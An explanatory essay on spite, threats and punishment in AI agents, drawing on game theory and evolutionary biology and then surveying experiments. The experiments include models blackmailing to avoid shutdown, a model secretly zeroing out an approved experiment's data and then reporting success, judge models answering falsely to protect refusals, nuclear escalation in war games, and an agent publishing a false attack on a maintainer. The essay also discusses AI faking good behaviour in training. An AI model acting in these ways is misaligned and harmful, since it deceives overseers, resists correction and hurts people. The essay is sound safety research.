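The weight *s* measures how spiteful the agent is. An agent with a weight of 0 cares only about its own payoff, and one with a weight of 1 would give up almost one unit of its own payoff to make the other side lose one unit. An agent with a negative weight is altruistic.

In the running example, carrying out the threat is worth −2 + 100*s* to the threatener, so if the weight *s* is above 0.02, the threatener prefers to carry it out even without a commitment.

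The table shows how a threatener's preferences change with its weight if it is spiteful only towards targets that refuse.

| Weight *s* | Value of a concession | Value of a refusal followed by harm | What the threatener wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −2 | A concession, and to walk away after a refusal |
| 0.05 | 10 | 3 | A concession, but it will cause the harm after a refusal |
| 0.2 | 10 | 18 | A refusal |

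Above a weight of 0.12, the threatener would rather be refused than paid. It then has a reason to demand more than the target could accept, so that it can punish the refusal.

Spite also weakens the defences against threats. An ordinary threatener profits only if the target gives in more than one time in six, but a spiteful threatener with a weight of 0.05 gains 3 even from a target that never gives in. A surrogate goal doesn't help much either, unless frustrating it satisfies the threatener's spite as much as the real harm would. Otherwise, the real threat is worth 8.6 on average to this threatener and the threat to burn 2 is worth 7.6, so it prefers the real threat.

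Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton explain in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023) that spite makes the losses from conflict seem smaller and victory more attractive. A spiteful agent minds its own losses in a war less if its enemy suffers losses too, and if it wins, it enjoys the enemy's defeat as well as the prize.

Suppose A and B both want a resource worth 100, and each would lose 10 by going to war. A thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, while B thinks A's chance is 60 per cent. If neither is spiteful, A expects 60 from war and B expects 30, so they can agree on any division that gives A between 60 and 70. If each is spiteful enough to value a loss of 1 to the other as much as a gain of 0.5 to itself, A will not accept less than about 67 and B will not accept less than about 37. These add up to more than 100, so no division satisfies both and they go to war.

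Spite can also cause suffering when nobody is bargaining. An agent with a general wish to harm others needs only a way to do so without giving up too much itself. If it can cause 100,000 units of harm by running suffering minds, and must give up 2 units of its own payoff to do so, it will prefer to cause the harm as long as it values each unit of harm at more than 0.00002 units of its own payoff.

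### General spite, vengefulness and spite towards a group

Macé and colleagues distinguish three kinds of spiteful preference. An agent with general spite values harm to anyone else. A vengeful agent values harm to those it thinks have wronged it or broken a rule. The third kind of spite is directed only at members of a particular group.

The differences matter to a target that is deciding whether to give in. A vengeful agent has nothing to avenge if the target complies, but one with general spite may cause the harm anyway. If the agent hates the target for belonging to some group, giving in usually won't end that hatred.

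Vengefulness is therefore the kind that best supports threats. It also depends on what the agent considers a wrong. If the two AIs that disagreed about how to divide 100 star systems were vengeful, each would see the other as the wrongdoer and want to punish it. Vengefulness has no natural limit. Macé and colleagues mention belief systems in which sinners suffer eternal torment, a punishment out of proportion to anything a person could do in one lifetime.

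An agent that punishes others to deter future wrongs is not vengeful in this sense, because it has no interest in the harm itself. It would stop punishing if punishment no longer deterred anyone.

### When success is relative

Morgan and Steiglitz (2003) begin *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation* with the biologist W. D. Hamilton's 1970 question of whether evolution could produce a creature "ready to harm itself in order to harm another more". Natural selection depends on how many offspring an animal leaves compared with others. An animal that harms itself should leave fewer offspring, but harming a rival can improve that comparison.

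Suppose an agent's success depends on how far its payoff exceeds its rivals' average. If it has ten rivals and gives up 2 to harm one of them by 100, the average falls by 10 and the agent gains 8 relative to it. If it has 100 rivals, the average falls by only 1 and the agent loses 1 relative to it. The agent benefits from harming one rival if the harm divided by the number of rivals is greater than what it gives up. Here, that means fewer than 50 rivals. If the agent could harm every rival by 100 with a single action, still giving up only 2, it would benefit however many rivals it had.

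Hamilton's rule, which Lehmann, Bargum and Reuter use in *An evolutionary analysis of the relationship between spite and altruism* (2006), gives the same number. It predicts that a trait will spread if *Rb* − *c* is positive, where *c* is the cost to the animal, *b* is the benefit to another animal and *R* is their genetic relatedness compared with the population average. That average includes the animal itself, which shares all its own genes, so an unrelated animal is slightly less similar to it than average. With *N* others in the population, *R* for an unrelated animal is −1/*N*. Harm of 100 is a benefit of −100, so at a cost of 2 the rule becomes 100/*N* − 2 > 0, which means *N* must be below 50.

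A strategy is evolutionarily stable if rare newcomers with a different strategy cannot spread. Biologists had mostly tested for this by assuming an infinite population, in which harming one rival would not change the average fitness. In *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, Schaffer (1988) extended the test to finite populations. In a small population, a harmful newcomer has an advantage because it never meets itself, so only its rivals suffer from what it does.

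Some biologists would call this selfishness rather than spite. Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020) argue in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite* that an animal that harms others indiscriminately in a small population benefits from the weaker competition, so its behaviour is selfish. They find that true spite can evolve only if animals direct the harm at less closely related individuals.

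Lehmann and colleagues show how spite can benefit the relatives of the spiteful individual. Suppose two families have two adults each, every adult has two young, and only four of the eight young can survive. Each adult can then expect one survivor. If one adult gives up one of its young to prevent a rival in the other family from having any, five young compete for the four places. The spiteful adult can now expect only 0.8 survivors, but its relative can expect 1.6, so harming the rival raises their family's total from 2 expected survivors to 2.4.

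This disagreement is about how behaviour affects the number of offspring, not what the animal wants. If harming rivals leaves an agent with more offspring, biologists call the harm selfish, but selection could still produce an agent that wants its rivals to suffer.

Spite can also evolve in large populations. Standard models compare each strategy's average payoff with that of the whole population. Morgan and Steiglitz combine this with a pairwise comparison, in which two individuals meet and the one with the lower payoff may switch to the other's strategy. A number, α, sets the influence of the pairwise comparison. Selection then works as if each individual received its own payoff minus α times its opponent's, so α has the same role as the weight *s* in the model of spite.

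In one simulation, 1,000 individuals competed for a resource worth 0.4. "Doves" shared it equally, and a "hawk" took all of it from a dove. Two hawks fought, which left each with −0.1 on average. Each individual also gave some weight, α, to making its opponent worse off. The population settled at 667 hawks when α was 0 and 815 when α was 0.1, and the doves disappeared when α was 0.2. As hawks took over, the average payoff fell from about 0.07 to −0.1, leaving everyone worse off.

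Morgan and Steiglitz expect α to be small in nature, where survival depends on more than the result of one contest. Developers could make it as large as they liked in a training tournament for AI systems, for example by keeping only the winner of each match.

Other forms of competition can have similar effects. *Spite and the scale of competition* (2004) found that earlier models in which spite evolved had often implicitly assumed local competition. *Spite is contagious in dynamic networks* (Fulker, Forber and colleagues, 2021) showed that costly harm can also emerge when individuals change both how they behave and whom they interact with.

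### Spite that others can see

Spite can also benefit an agent when only its own payoff counts, because others may back down if they know it is spiteful. Economists study this by letting selection act on preferences instead of actions. Each player acts on its preferences, but its success depends only on its material payoff.

Suppose two firms sell the same product at a price of 12 minus the total amount they produce. If both care only about profit, each produces 4 and earns 16. Suppose instead that the first firm values a loss to its rival one third as much as an equal gain to itself, and the rival knows this. The spiteful firm produces 4.8, and the rival cuts its own output to 3.6 to keep the price from falling too far.

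| | Neither firm is spiteful | Only the first firm is spiteful | Both firms are spiteful |
|---|---|---|---|
| First firm's profit | 16 | 17.28 | 13.5 |
| Second firm's profit | 16 | 12.96 | 13.5 |

The first firm earns more by being spiteful, and the second then does better by being spiteful too. Both end up with less than if neither had been spiteful.

Possajennikov found in *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences* that spite is evolutionarily stable in many games of this type. In this one, the stable weight is one third. In *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) examined whether a population would reach such a state. In games where each player's output lowers its rival's price by less than 40 per cent as much as it lowers its own, the population converged on a single moderate level of spite, whatever mix of altruistic, selfish and spiteful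 players it started with. By their formula, the weight increases the more the players affect each other, and approaches one sixth at the top of this range. That figure is specific to this kind of game, but it is far more than the 0.02 that would make a threat credible in the running example.

Heifetz and colleagues explain why a little spite nearly always benefits the player who has it in such games. If the first firm's weight is 0.03, it produces slightly more than the most profitable amount, which would lower its profit by only about 0.006 if its rival didn't react. But the rival reacts by producing less, which adds about 0.16. A firm that is already producing the best amount loses very little by producing slightly more, whereas it gains from any reduction in its rival's output.

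How others respond to aggression largely determines whether selection favours spite. Selection favours it in games where toughness makes the other side back off, as in Chicken or the example of the two firms. If the other side responds in kind, as in an arms race, a reputation for spite only provokes more aggression. Selection can then favour some concern for others instead, because restraint on one side leads to restraint on the other.

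The advantage also depends on others knowing about the spite. Possajennikov found that only selfish preferences are stable if players can't observe each other's preferences. Heifetz and colleagues studied a different bias, overconfidence, when players could sometimes observe it in each other. The more often they could, the more overconfidence evolved, and it disappeared only if they never could. If spite follows the same pattern, some of it could persist even if players only occasionally observe each other's preferences.

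DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton point out in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* that these models assume everyone adapts to everyone else's preferences, which leaves out some ways of resisting a spiteful player. If the second firm committed to producing 4 whatever happened, the spiteful firm would earn about 15.6, less than the 16 it could earn by being selfish. Once such commitments are allowed, spite is no longer the only stable outcome.

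DiGiovanni and colleagues then show how spite could return. An agent that plays one game can easily learn a fixed action, but an agent that plays many different games would need a separate rule for each. A single preference can guide it in all of them. In their simulations, populations again developed spiteful or altruistic preferences when the penalty for learning separate rules was large enough. An AI system that must handle many kinds of situations might be in a similar position.

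An AI could also make itself spiteful on purpose. Miller and colleagues quote the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's suggestion that an AI might add a desire for revenge to its goals and reveal it to an opponent to deter an attack. A careful AI would add only as much of this desire as it needed, and direct it only at attackers. Spite produced by selection isn't limited in these ways, and can persist after it stops being advantageous.

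### Spite and revenge among humans

*Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* describes spiteful actions as rare in animals but surprisingly common in humans. In money-burning experiments, people can pay to destroy some of another participant's money. Zizzo and Oswald (2001) found in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* that most participants did so. Someone who gives up 10 pence to destroy a pound acts as if the other person's loss counted at least a tenth as much as their own gain. But richer participants had more money destroyed, so envy or a sense of unfairness may explain much of this behaviour.

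In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (Fehr and Gächter, 2002), participants in groups of four could contribute to a shared project, then pay to reduce other members' earnings by three times the amount they paid. The groups changed every round so that nobody met the same person twice. Even so, 84 per cent of participants punished someone at least once, usually a person who had contributed less than average. Someone who punished purely to make the other person worse off would have to give that person's losses at least one third as much weight as their own.

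Surveys suggest that some people have stronger wishes to harm others. *What is malevolence?*, an online research review, cites a study of more than 37,000 people in which over 16 per cent agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant suffering themselves. Agreeing with a statement is easier than acting on it, and respondents might have taken "some people" to mean only those who have done something terrible.

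Deterrence probably helped vengefulness to evolve, because people are less likely to attack someone who will retaliate. But deterrence doesn't seem to be vengeful people's aim. Macé and colleagues quote a 2019 review by Jackson, Choi and Gelfand, which reports that people often give deterrence as their reason for revenge, but decide how severe a punishment should be based more on how bad the offence was than on whether the punishment will prevent another. Vengeful people also tend to feel less safe than others, which would be odd if they took revenge to protect themselves.

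Macé and colleagues suggest that vengefulness may have evolved as a deterrent and then spread to situations where it deters nobody, or that it may have had other causes as well. The first possibility is worrying for AI because it would mean that selecting for useful punishment produced a desire to punish.

Serious, general spite appears to be rare. Macé and colleagues write that few people want to seriously harm others unconditionally, but that the wish to punish wrongdoers is found everywhere and hostility to outsiders has played a large part in genocides and war crimes. One theory is that this hostility evolved when groups of men competed for mates.

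### How training might make an AI spiteful

Developers train AI systems by repeatedly adjusting them so that they score better on some measure. Macé and colleagues describe four ways in which this might produce spite:

- **It works as a commitment.** If other agents in training can tell that an agent will retaliate whatever it costs, they may give in to its demands. The agent then scores better, and training reinforces its spite.
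- **Harming others raises the score.** If developers keep whichever of several agents scores highest, an agent can win by lowering the others' scores. It may come to value harming them for its own sake.
- **The AI learns it from people.** An AI that imitates humans may copy people who retaliate when they have nothing to gain. Human negotiators also tend to overestimate how far their interests conflict, so an AI that learns from them might conclude that people want their opponents to lose.
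- **It generalises badly from what it learned.** An AI might learn to punish in situations where punishment is useful, then do so in others where it isn't.

Bad generalisation could happen even if the agents never harmed each other in training. Suppose several agents learn to cooperate because each would respond to a single betrayal by punishing the offender for ever. If nobody betrays anyone during training, the agents never carry out the punishment, so training doesn't discourage them from making it so harsh. After training, one misunderstanding could trigger it. A system may also learn a desire to hurt cheats more easily than it learns to calculate how much punishment is needed to deter them.

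The evidence for these routes comes mainly from evolutionary models and human behaviour, and AI training differs from both. A language model that learns mostly from text and human ratings may never compete directly with other agents. The first two routes would then matter less, and imitation would matter more. Macé and colleagues say they would revise their view of the problem's importance if they had a clearer idea of how often developers will use methods that favour spite.

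### Changes to training

Macé and colleagues argue that developers should try to reduce spite even in an AI whose goals they have otherwise failed to control. An agent usually tries to preserve its preferences, because a future version with different preferences would stop pursuing its current aims. So if developers can make an AI less spiteful early on, it might stay that way.

Some of their proposals change how developers score an AI:

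- Judge each agent by its own results instead of by whether it beats the others.
- Give agents some reward for benefiting others.
- Search for situations that provoke conflict, and penalise the AI if it responds spitefully.

Scoring an agent against the average of ten rivals can have the same effect as rewarding it with 0.1 for every unit that a rival loses. Developers could remove this incentive to harm rivals by scoring the agent only on its own results, or offset it by adding a reward of 0.1 for every unit that a rival gains.

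Other proposals change what the AI learns from. Developers could replace zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills, and remove games like Chicken, in which toughness makes the other side back down. They could also tell the people who provide training examples how to behave in conflicts, and filter out examples of pointless retaliation.

Some competitive training may be hard to give up. In a proposed safety method called Debate, for instance, two AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge find the truth, and one wins only if the other loses. Macé and colleagues would keep such games where safety depends on them. Developers also might not adopt the changes to training unless they knew their systems wouldn't become much less capable.

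A partial reduction in spite may not achieve much. Lowering the weight from 0.05 to 0.03 in the running example does not change whether the agent carries out its threat, because both weights are above 0.02. When the agent loses very little by causing harm, the weight would have to be almost zero. A partial reduction helps more when both sides lose a lot from conflict. In the war between A and B, reducing both weights from 0.5 to 0.2 would make a peaceful agreement possible again.

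### The case against reducing spite

If spite helps an agent bargain, removing it could put the agent at a disadvantage. In the example of the two firms, a selfish firm facing a spiteful one earns 12.96, but would earn 13.5 if it were spiteful too. An AI that shared human values but lacked spite might similarly get worse deals from a hostile AI that knew this, and people would lose out.

Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be fairly small, because other agents may not know how an AI's developers have shaped its preferences, or may have committed to their demands without taking those preferences into account. They also expect these changes to matter most when developers have failed to give an AI the goals they intended. In that case, people would have no reason to help the AI that gets a worse deal.

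The second reply is stronger. AI systems may be able to inspect each other, so a change in one system's preferences could affect how others treat it. But if the other agents can't see that an AI is spiteful, its spite doesn't improve its bargaining position and only makes it more willing to cause harm. Macé and colleagues conclude that reducing spite is moderately more likely to do good than harm.

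Another difficulty is that AI systems may sometimes need to punish others. An agent that never retaliated would be easy to exploit and could not help deter attacks on any allies it had. Macé and colleagues want an AI to be able to punish in order to discourage bad behaviour, but not because it wants the offender to suffer.

It may be hard to tell a vengeful AI from an updateless one, which follows the policy it would have chosen in advance. One could test whether an AI still punishes an offender when nobody will find out and the two will never meet again. A vengeful AI would, but an updateless one might too, because a predictable punisher faces fewer attacks. Macé and colleagues suggest examining the AI's reasoning as well as its behaviour, and say researchers still need to work out what would count as strong evidence of spite. An updateless policy of punishment might be desirable in principle,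 but they think it could be difficult to train one reliably.

The most serious doubt is whether developers can influence the goals of an AI that has otherwise escaped their control. Macé and colleagues consider two accounts of how an AI acquires its goals.

On one account, an AI in training first develops rough motives that help it to score well, such as a tendency to harm agents that get in its way, and some of these later settle into a stable goal. The AI may then realise that it is in training and behave well so that it can pursue this goal afterwards. At that point, further training might change its behaviour without changing what it wants, so developers would have to reduce its spite before then. They would also need to predict which motives their training would produce and how those motives would combine.

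On the other account, the order matters little, and the result depends on the scoring rule and on which solutions are easiest for the system to learn. A scoring rule that rewarded spite less could then produce a less spiteful AI, even if the rule were wrong in other ways. But this would fail if training favoured an AI that only pretended to accept the rule, or if the AI generalised wrongly from it when circumstances changed.

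Macé and colleagues say that current knowledge doesn't strongly rule out reducing spite in such an AI, and that some of the changes may be easy enough for developers to accept. They don't claim that reducing spite is possible, or that they know which account is right. They would reconsider if researchers found, for example, that AI systems trained in competitive settings don't form motives about what other agents want, or that harmful early motives never survive in the final goal.

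## What current language models do when they can threaten or punish

Researchers can compare arguments about how training might produce threats or spite with the behaviour of existing AI systems. They have given language models the chance to blackmail people, threaten each other with nuclear weapons and have each other's behaviour penalised. At least one AI agent has also publicly attacked a real person who turned down its work.

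A model that does something harmful may be making a threat for gain or acting out of spite. It might also be following cues in its instructions, or imitating its training text, in which characters who learn a damaging secret tend to use it. Few experiments cleanly separate these explanations.

### Blackmail to avoid a shutdown

In June 2025, the AI company Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of experiments in which language models worked as agents in simulated companies. In the best-known scenario, a model could try to prevent its shutdown by threatening to expose an extramarital affair.

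The paper *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints Anthropic's conclusion that models from every major developer the company tested showed at least some willingness to do serious harm, including blackmail, corporate espionage and, in extreme scenarios, actions that could lead to someone's death. Anthropic attributed this to deliberate strategic reasoning rather than confusion. At the time, it knew of no such case in real use.

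The blackmail is a threat for gain, and spite isn't needed to explain it. The threat is meant to get the person to cancel the shutdown, and exposing the affair after a refusal would not keep the model running. But the set-up also resembles a familiar kind of story, with a secret, a deadline and only one obvious way out, so a model that was merely continuing the story might write the same message. The experiment measured how often models made the threat, not how often they would carry it out.

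*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a July follow-up (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), reports that Anthropic has made substantial progress with newer models on the original blackmail tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not blackmail anyone, but its blackmail rate rose to about 7 per cent when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test. Some of the improvement may therefore depend on the model recognising the test, although interfering with a model's internals could also change its behaviour in other ways.

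### What newer models do in other scenarios

In the follow-up, Lynch and colleagues looked for new kinds of failure in simulated workplaces. They tested models from six developers, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In most scenarios, an AI auditor played the other characters, and the researchers ran each scenario 20 times per model.

In one scenario, the model works as a research agent and objects to an experiment its team has approved, because the experiment would remove another AI system's ability to withdraw consent. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one run it replaced the experiment's data with zeros, then reported that everything had gone well. Across a total of 220 runs, the other 11 models interfered secretly only once, but many blocked or changed the work without permission and told the team.

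Gemini did not threaten anyone. It reasoned that the team would restart the job if it cancelled it openly, so it secretly pursued the result it wanted. An agent that can get its way secretly doesn't need anyone to make a concession, so a fall in threats could mean that models have found other methods.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did draft a threat when a user asked it to help her win a fellow board member's vote. She asked for confidential material about him, and Gemini found a personnel note about an undisclosed relationship with a former employee. It drafted a message that would remind him of the relationship without mentioning it, and described the message as "entirely deniable". The user's request prompted the threat and she stood to gain from it, so the case is evidence that AI could make extortion easier for people, regardless of the AI's own goals.

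Lynch and colleagues also gave models a way to have another model punished. Each model judged 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as an order to maintain a system for monitoring citizens. The judge had to say whether Claude had followed its instructions, and the correct answer was always no. The researchers varied what they told the judge about how developers would use its answer.

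| What the judge was told | Wrong answers, Claude Mythos Preview | Wrong answers, Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| "No" will train future models not to refuse | 86% | 74% |
| "Yes" will train future models to refuse more | 17% | 3% |
| Nothing about how the answer will be used | 28% | 19% |

Only the stated consequence changed, so this is better evidence about motive than the blackmail result. The Claude models gave false answers to protect behaviour they approved of, which is closer to loyalty than to spite. When the researchers let judges decline to answer, Mythos Preview's error rate in the first case fell to about 4 per cent and Opus 4.8's to about 17 per cent.

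Models from other developers made far fewer errors (11 per cent for GPT-5.5 in the first case, and 1 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro). This doesn't show that they are more honest in general, because Lynch and colleagues chose transcripts about issues that matter to Claude models.

### Threats in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. In each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. Each then announced what it intended to do and privately chose what it would actually do, without seeing the other's choice.

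The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, an "accident" replaced a model's action with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told that the change wasn't deliberate. The table shows the percentage of each model's games in which it reached each level of escalation.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear threats or worse | 100% | 93% | 100% |
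| Use of tactical nuclear weapons or worse | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Threats of strategic nuclear strikes or worse | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 14% | 7% |

These percentages are based on only 14 appearances per model, counting a game a model played against itself as two. GPT-5.2's two all-out wars were accidents, though it had already chosen extreme actions. Gemini started its one all-out war deliberately, on the fourth turn.

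Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had announced in nearly three quarters of turns, and Gemini did so in half. When Claude departed from its announcements, it often went further. Its mild actions matched what it had said 84 per cent of the time, but 60 per cent of its most aggressive actions went beyond what it had said, so an opponent who took its threats at face value would have underestimated the danger.

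Threats seldom worked. Payne counted 268 nuclear threats or attacks after which he could observe the opponent's response. The opponent became less aggressive only 25 per cent of the time, and 18 per cent of the time after the use of tactical nuclear weapons or anything worse.

If targets in the running example gave in 25 per cent of the time, the threatener would still gain 1 on average, but it would carry out three threats in four and the target would lose 77.5 on average. At 18 per cent, the threatener would barely break even. The comparison makes threats look more effective than they were, though, because becoming less aggressive is not the same as conceding. The models had eight ways to concede, from a minimal concession to complete surrender, and no model chose one in any game.

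Escalating could still make sense, since the models were also fighting for territory and could take it by force. A real leader would have more reason to make a small concession, because in the game giving up meant losing and the deaths in a nuclear war were imaginary.

Time limits had a large effect on GPT-5.2. In games without a deadline, it was restrained and lost every game against other models, but it won three quarters of the games with a deadline. In one game it held back for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear campaign just before the deadline, and an accident turned the campaign into all-out war. Its opponent, Gemini, had just cited GPT-5.2's record of not following through, but that record was a poor guide to what GPT-5.2 would do when it was about to lose. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with different crises, so he can't fully separate their effect from the rest of the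 story.

The models threatened for gain, and Payne's results include no sign that they valued destruction for its own sake. But the instructions probably account for some of their style. Gemini often described its unpredictability as a tool, and the instructions had described one of the two leaders as unpredictable. Claude made a similar remark when it played that leader, although GPT-5.2 never treated unpredictability as a strategy. The models also spoke of an opportunity that might not return, which Payne counts as support for a theory about rising powers, but Claude's reasoning shows that the scenario had described the opportunity that way.

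The models are probably also imitating human writing. Payne remarks that some of Gemini's reasoning could have come straight from Schelling's book *Arms and Influence*, and a model that has read many books on nuclear strategy may reproduce how strategists write. Its decisions could still cause harm if someone gave it real authority.

Each model also played one game against itself. Two copies of Claude had strong reason to believe each other's threats, yet they used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn, and their game ended in seven turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also rated each other as highly credible, and their game lasted the full 40 turns. One game per model is weak evidence, but the results fit the earlier point that a target can believe a threat and still not give in.

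Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros ran an earlier tournament of repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, in which a Gemini model exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against those that defected. OpenAI's models stayed cooperative even when this was disastrous for them. Retaliation can benefit a player in a repeated game because it discourages further defections, so Gemini's behaviour isn't evidence of spite either.

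### Training models on "dark" personality traits

Psychologists call the personality traits of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others) the Dark Triad. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained language models to answer as someone with an extreme form of these traits would, then checked whether the models' other behaviour changed.

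The researchers started with seven models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3, all well behind the latest systems. The training examples came from standard personality questionnaires. Each example paired a statement with the answer that scores highest for the trait, either "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree". The set for Machiavellianism had only 36 examples, and the largest set, which combined all three traits, had about 140.

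The changes extended beyond the questionnaires. One test used moral dilemmas in which the harmful action was wrong by any common standard, because even its results didn't justify it. The original models approved of the harm in 22 per cent of cases. This rose to 54 per cent after training on Machiavellianism, 50 per cent after psychopathy and 40 per cent after narcissism. Training on the opposite answers lowered the models' scores for dark traits.

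All the models trained on dark traits scored highest on Machiavellianism, whichever trait they were meant to learn, so the training didn't produce three distinct personalities. Results also varied a lot within each group.

One of two tests relevant to spite was a questionnaire that measured, among other things, pleasure in others' pain. On this scale from 1 to 5, where a lower score means more pleasure, the average fell from 4.6 to 2.4 in the models trained on Machiavellianism. But these models had just learned to agree with unpleasant statements, so the result may show only that they played the same character on another questionnaire.

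In the other test, models could lie to a second player about payoffs. Some lies raised the model's own payoff at the other player's expense. Others mainly left the other player worse off, because the truth would have helped that player and lowered the model's own payoff little or not at all. The type of training accounted for about 32 per cent of the variation in lies for gain, but only 5 per cent of the variation in the other kind. The models trained on narcissism told noticeably more of both. Overall, the training made models more willing to harm others for an advantage, but there is much weaker evidence that it made them more willing to do harm for its own sake.

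Based on a separate study of 318 people, Lulla and colleagues argue that the models behave like people with dark traits. The parallel is weak for narcissism, because their statistical model predicted new participants' narcissism no better than guessing the average. The more useful result is that a small amount of training can bring out a harmful character that a model has presumably learned from human text. This supports the worry that an AI might learn spite by imitation, although the researchers brought this character out on purpose.

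### Tests of rash commitments and work on malevolent personas

An AI system without bad motives can still make a conflict worse, for example by recommending a hasty commitment that rules out a safe Pareto improvement (SPI).

The Center on Long-Term Risk began testing language models for this in 2026. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* lists several failures to look for:

- The model recommends a commitment that could rule out an SPI, or agrees to one that the user asks for.
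- It doesn't suggest an SPI when one would clearly help.
- It misunderstands what an SPI is, or rejects one because it is confused about the other side's incentives.
- It makes a high-stakes decision without looking into such options, although it has the time and the tools.

The tests are meant to start with ordinary conversations and move on to negotiations between AI agents. Later tests might use more elaborate games, including Payne's nuclear simulation. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) gives more detail on how to run the tests and which answers count as unambiguously bad.

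The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* mentions a brief report on its first tests and says that a lack of staff is holding the work back. The research agenda offers only an informal observation that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs, even when given a lot of background material. That would be a lack of skill, which isn't evidence about whether models are disposed to harm anyone. If a model endorses a rash commitment because a user asked for it, the result may show only that the model follows instructions. DiGiovanni expects clear failures in just a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining situations, and is unsure how well findings about today's models will apply to future ones.

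The Center's other line of work is on the characters, or personas, that models adopt. In the first half of 2026 it studied how to teach a model one personality trait without also teaching it others. One method it examined was inoculation prompting, in which trainers explicitly ask the model to show an unwanted trait during training so that it is less likely to show the trait unasked. The Center has since decided to concentrate on malevolent personas, and Lulla and colleagues' results suggest why this work matters.

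### An agent that attacked a real person

In February 2026, an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, rejected it because the project requires each change to involve a human who understands it. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent then looked into his past work and personal details and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. The post presented invented details as facts. In a second post, the agent concluded that one should "fight back". It later apologised and carried on submitting code to other projects.

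The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote on his blog on 12 February that the code was clearly AI-generated. He said the agent appeared to run on OpenClaw, software that lets people run AI agents on their own computers with little supervision. Shambaugh had left the task for newcomers, which is one reason he didn't want an AI to do it.

Shambaugh thought it more than likely that no human had told the agent to attack him. He wrote this before the person running the agent came forward, without knowing what instructions it had. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* refers more cautiously to an "alleged" AI agent and notes that much of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for such agents, clearly came from humans pretending to be AI.

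If the agent did act alone, its post wasn't a threat in the strict sense, because it gave no warning before causing the harm. Shambaugh interprets the post as an attempt to pressure him into accepting the code, and so do Lynch and colleagues. On that reading, the agent resembles the threatener who carries out part of a threat to show that the rest may follow. The post could also have been plain retaliation, or imitation. Angry posts that accuse a maintainer of gatekeeping are common online, and one reader thought this one followed a standard pattern. An agent that imitates people who lash out might also imitate their apologies, so the apology doesn't show which explanation is right.

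The attack failed, but Shambaugh thinks a similar one could work today against someone with more to hide. Another reader noted that a human blackmailer risks prison, but a person who sets up an agent may not be liable if they never intended any blackmail. Extortion is rare among humans largely because of policing, so this gap in liability could lead to more extortion even if agents are no more inclined to it than people are.

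### Why these results do not measure the risk of cosmic-scale harm

A blackmail rate is the proportion of runs in which a model makes a threat in one situation. Researchers usually choose that situation because it is likely to produce bad behaviour. Lynch and colleagues searched for failures and adjusted their scenarios to the models they tested, so they warn against reading their figures as general rates. To estimate the risk in the real world, one would also need to know how often such situations arise.

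The samples are also far too small to detect rare events. If a behaviour never appears in 20 runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 16 per cent. To be reasonably confident that the rate was below one in a million, researchers would need about three million runs in which the behaviour never appeared, and even a rate that low could matter if the harm were large enough.

For threats to cause vast suffering, an AI would also have to control enormous resources, be able to create suffering with them, bind itself to carrying out a threat and meet a target that refused to give in. No experiment has measured how likely these four conditions are. If each has a probability between one in ten and one in ten thousand, their combined probability is between one in ten thousand and one in ten thousand trillion. Learning that a model blackmails people in 7 per cent of tests instead of 70 per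 cent would lower the final estimate by a factor of ten, but the combined probability of the other four conditions is uncertain by a factor of a trillion.

The models also change quickly. Anthropic greatly reduced blackmail in its own tests within about a year, and Lulla and colleagues made models behave much worse with a few dozen examples. Neither result shows what a much more capable system would want, since developers may train it differently and it may compete with other AI systems in ways today's models don't.

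Good behaviour in small conflicts is weak evidence of how an agent would behave in large ones. Kokotajlo argued, in discussing reputation, that one threat could be devastating enough to settle everything. An agent able to make such a threat would gain little from blackmailing an executive or attacking a volunteer beforehand, and people might shut it down for doing so.
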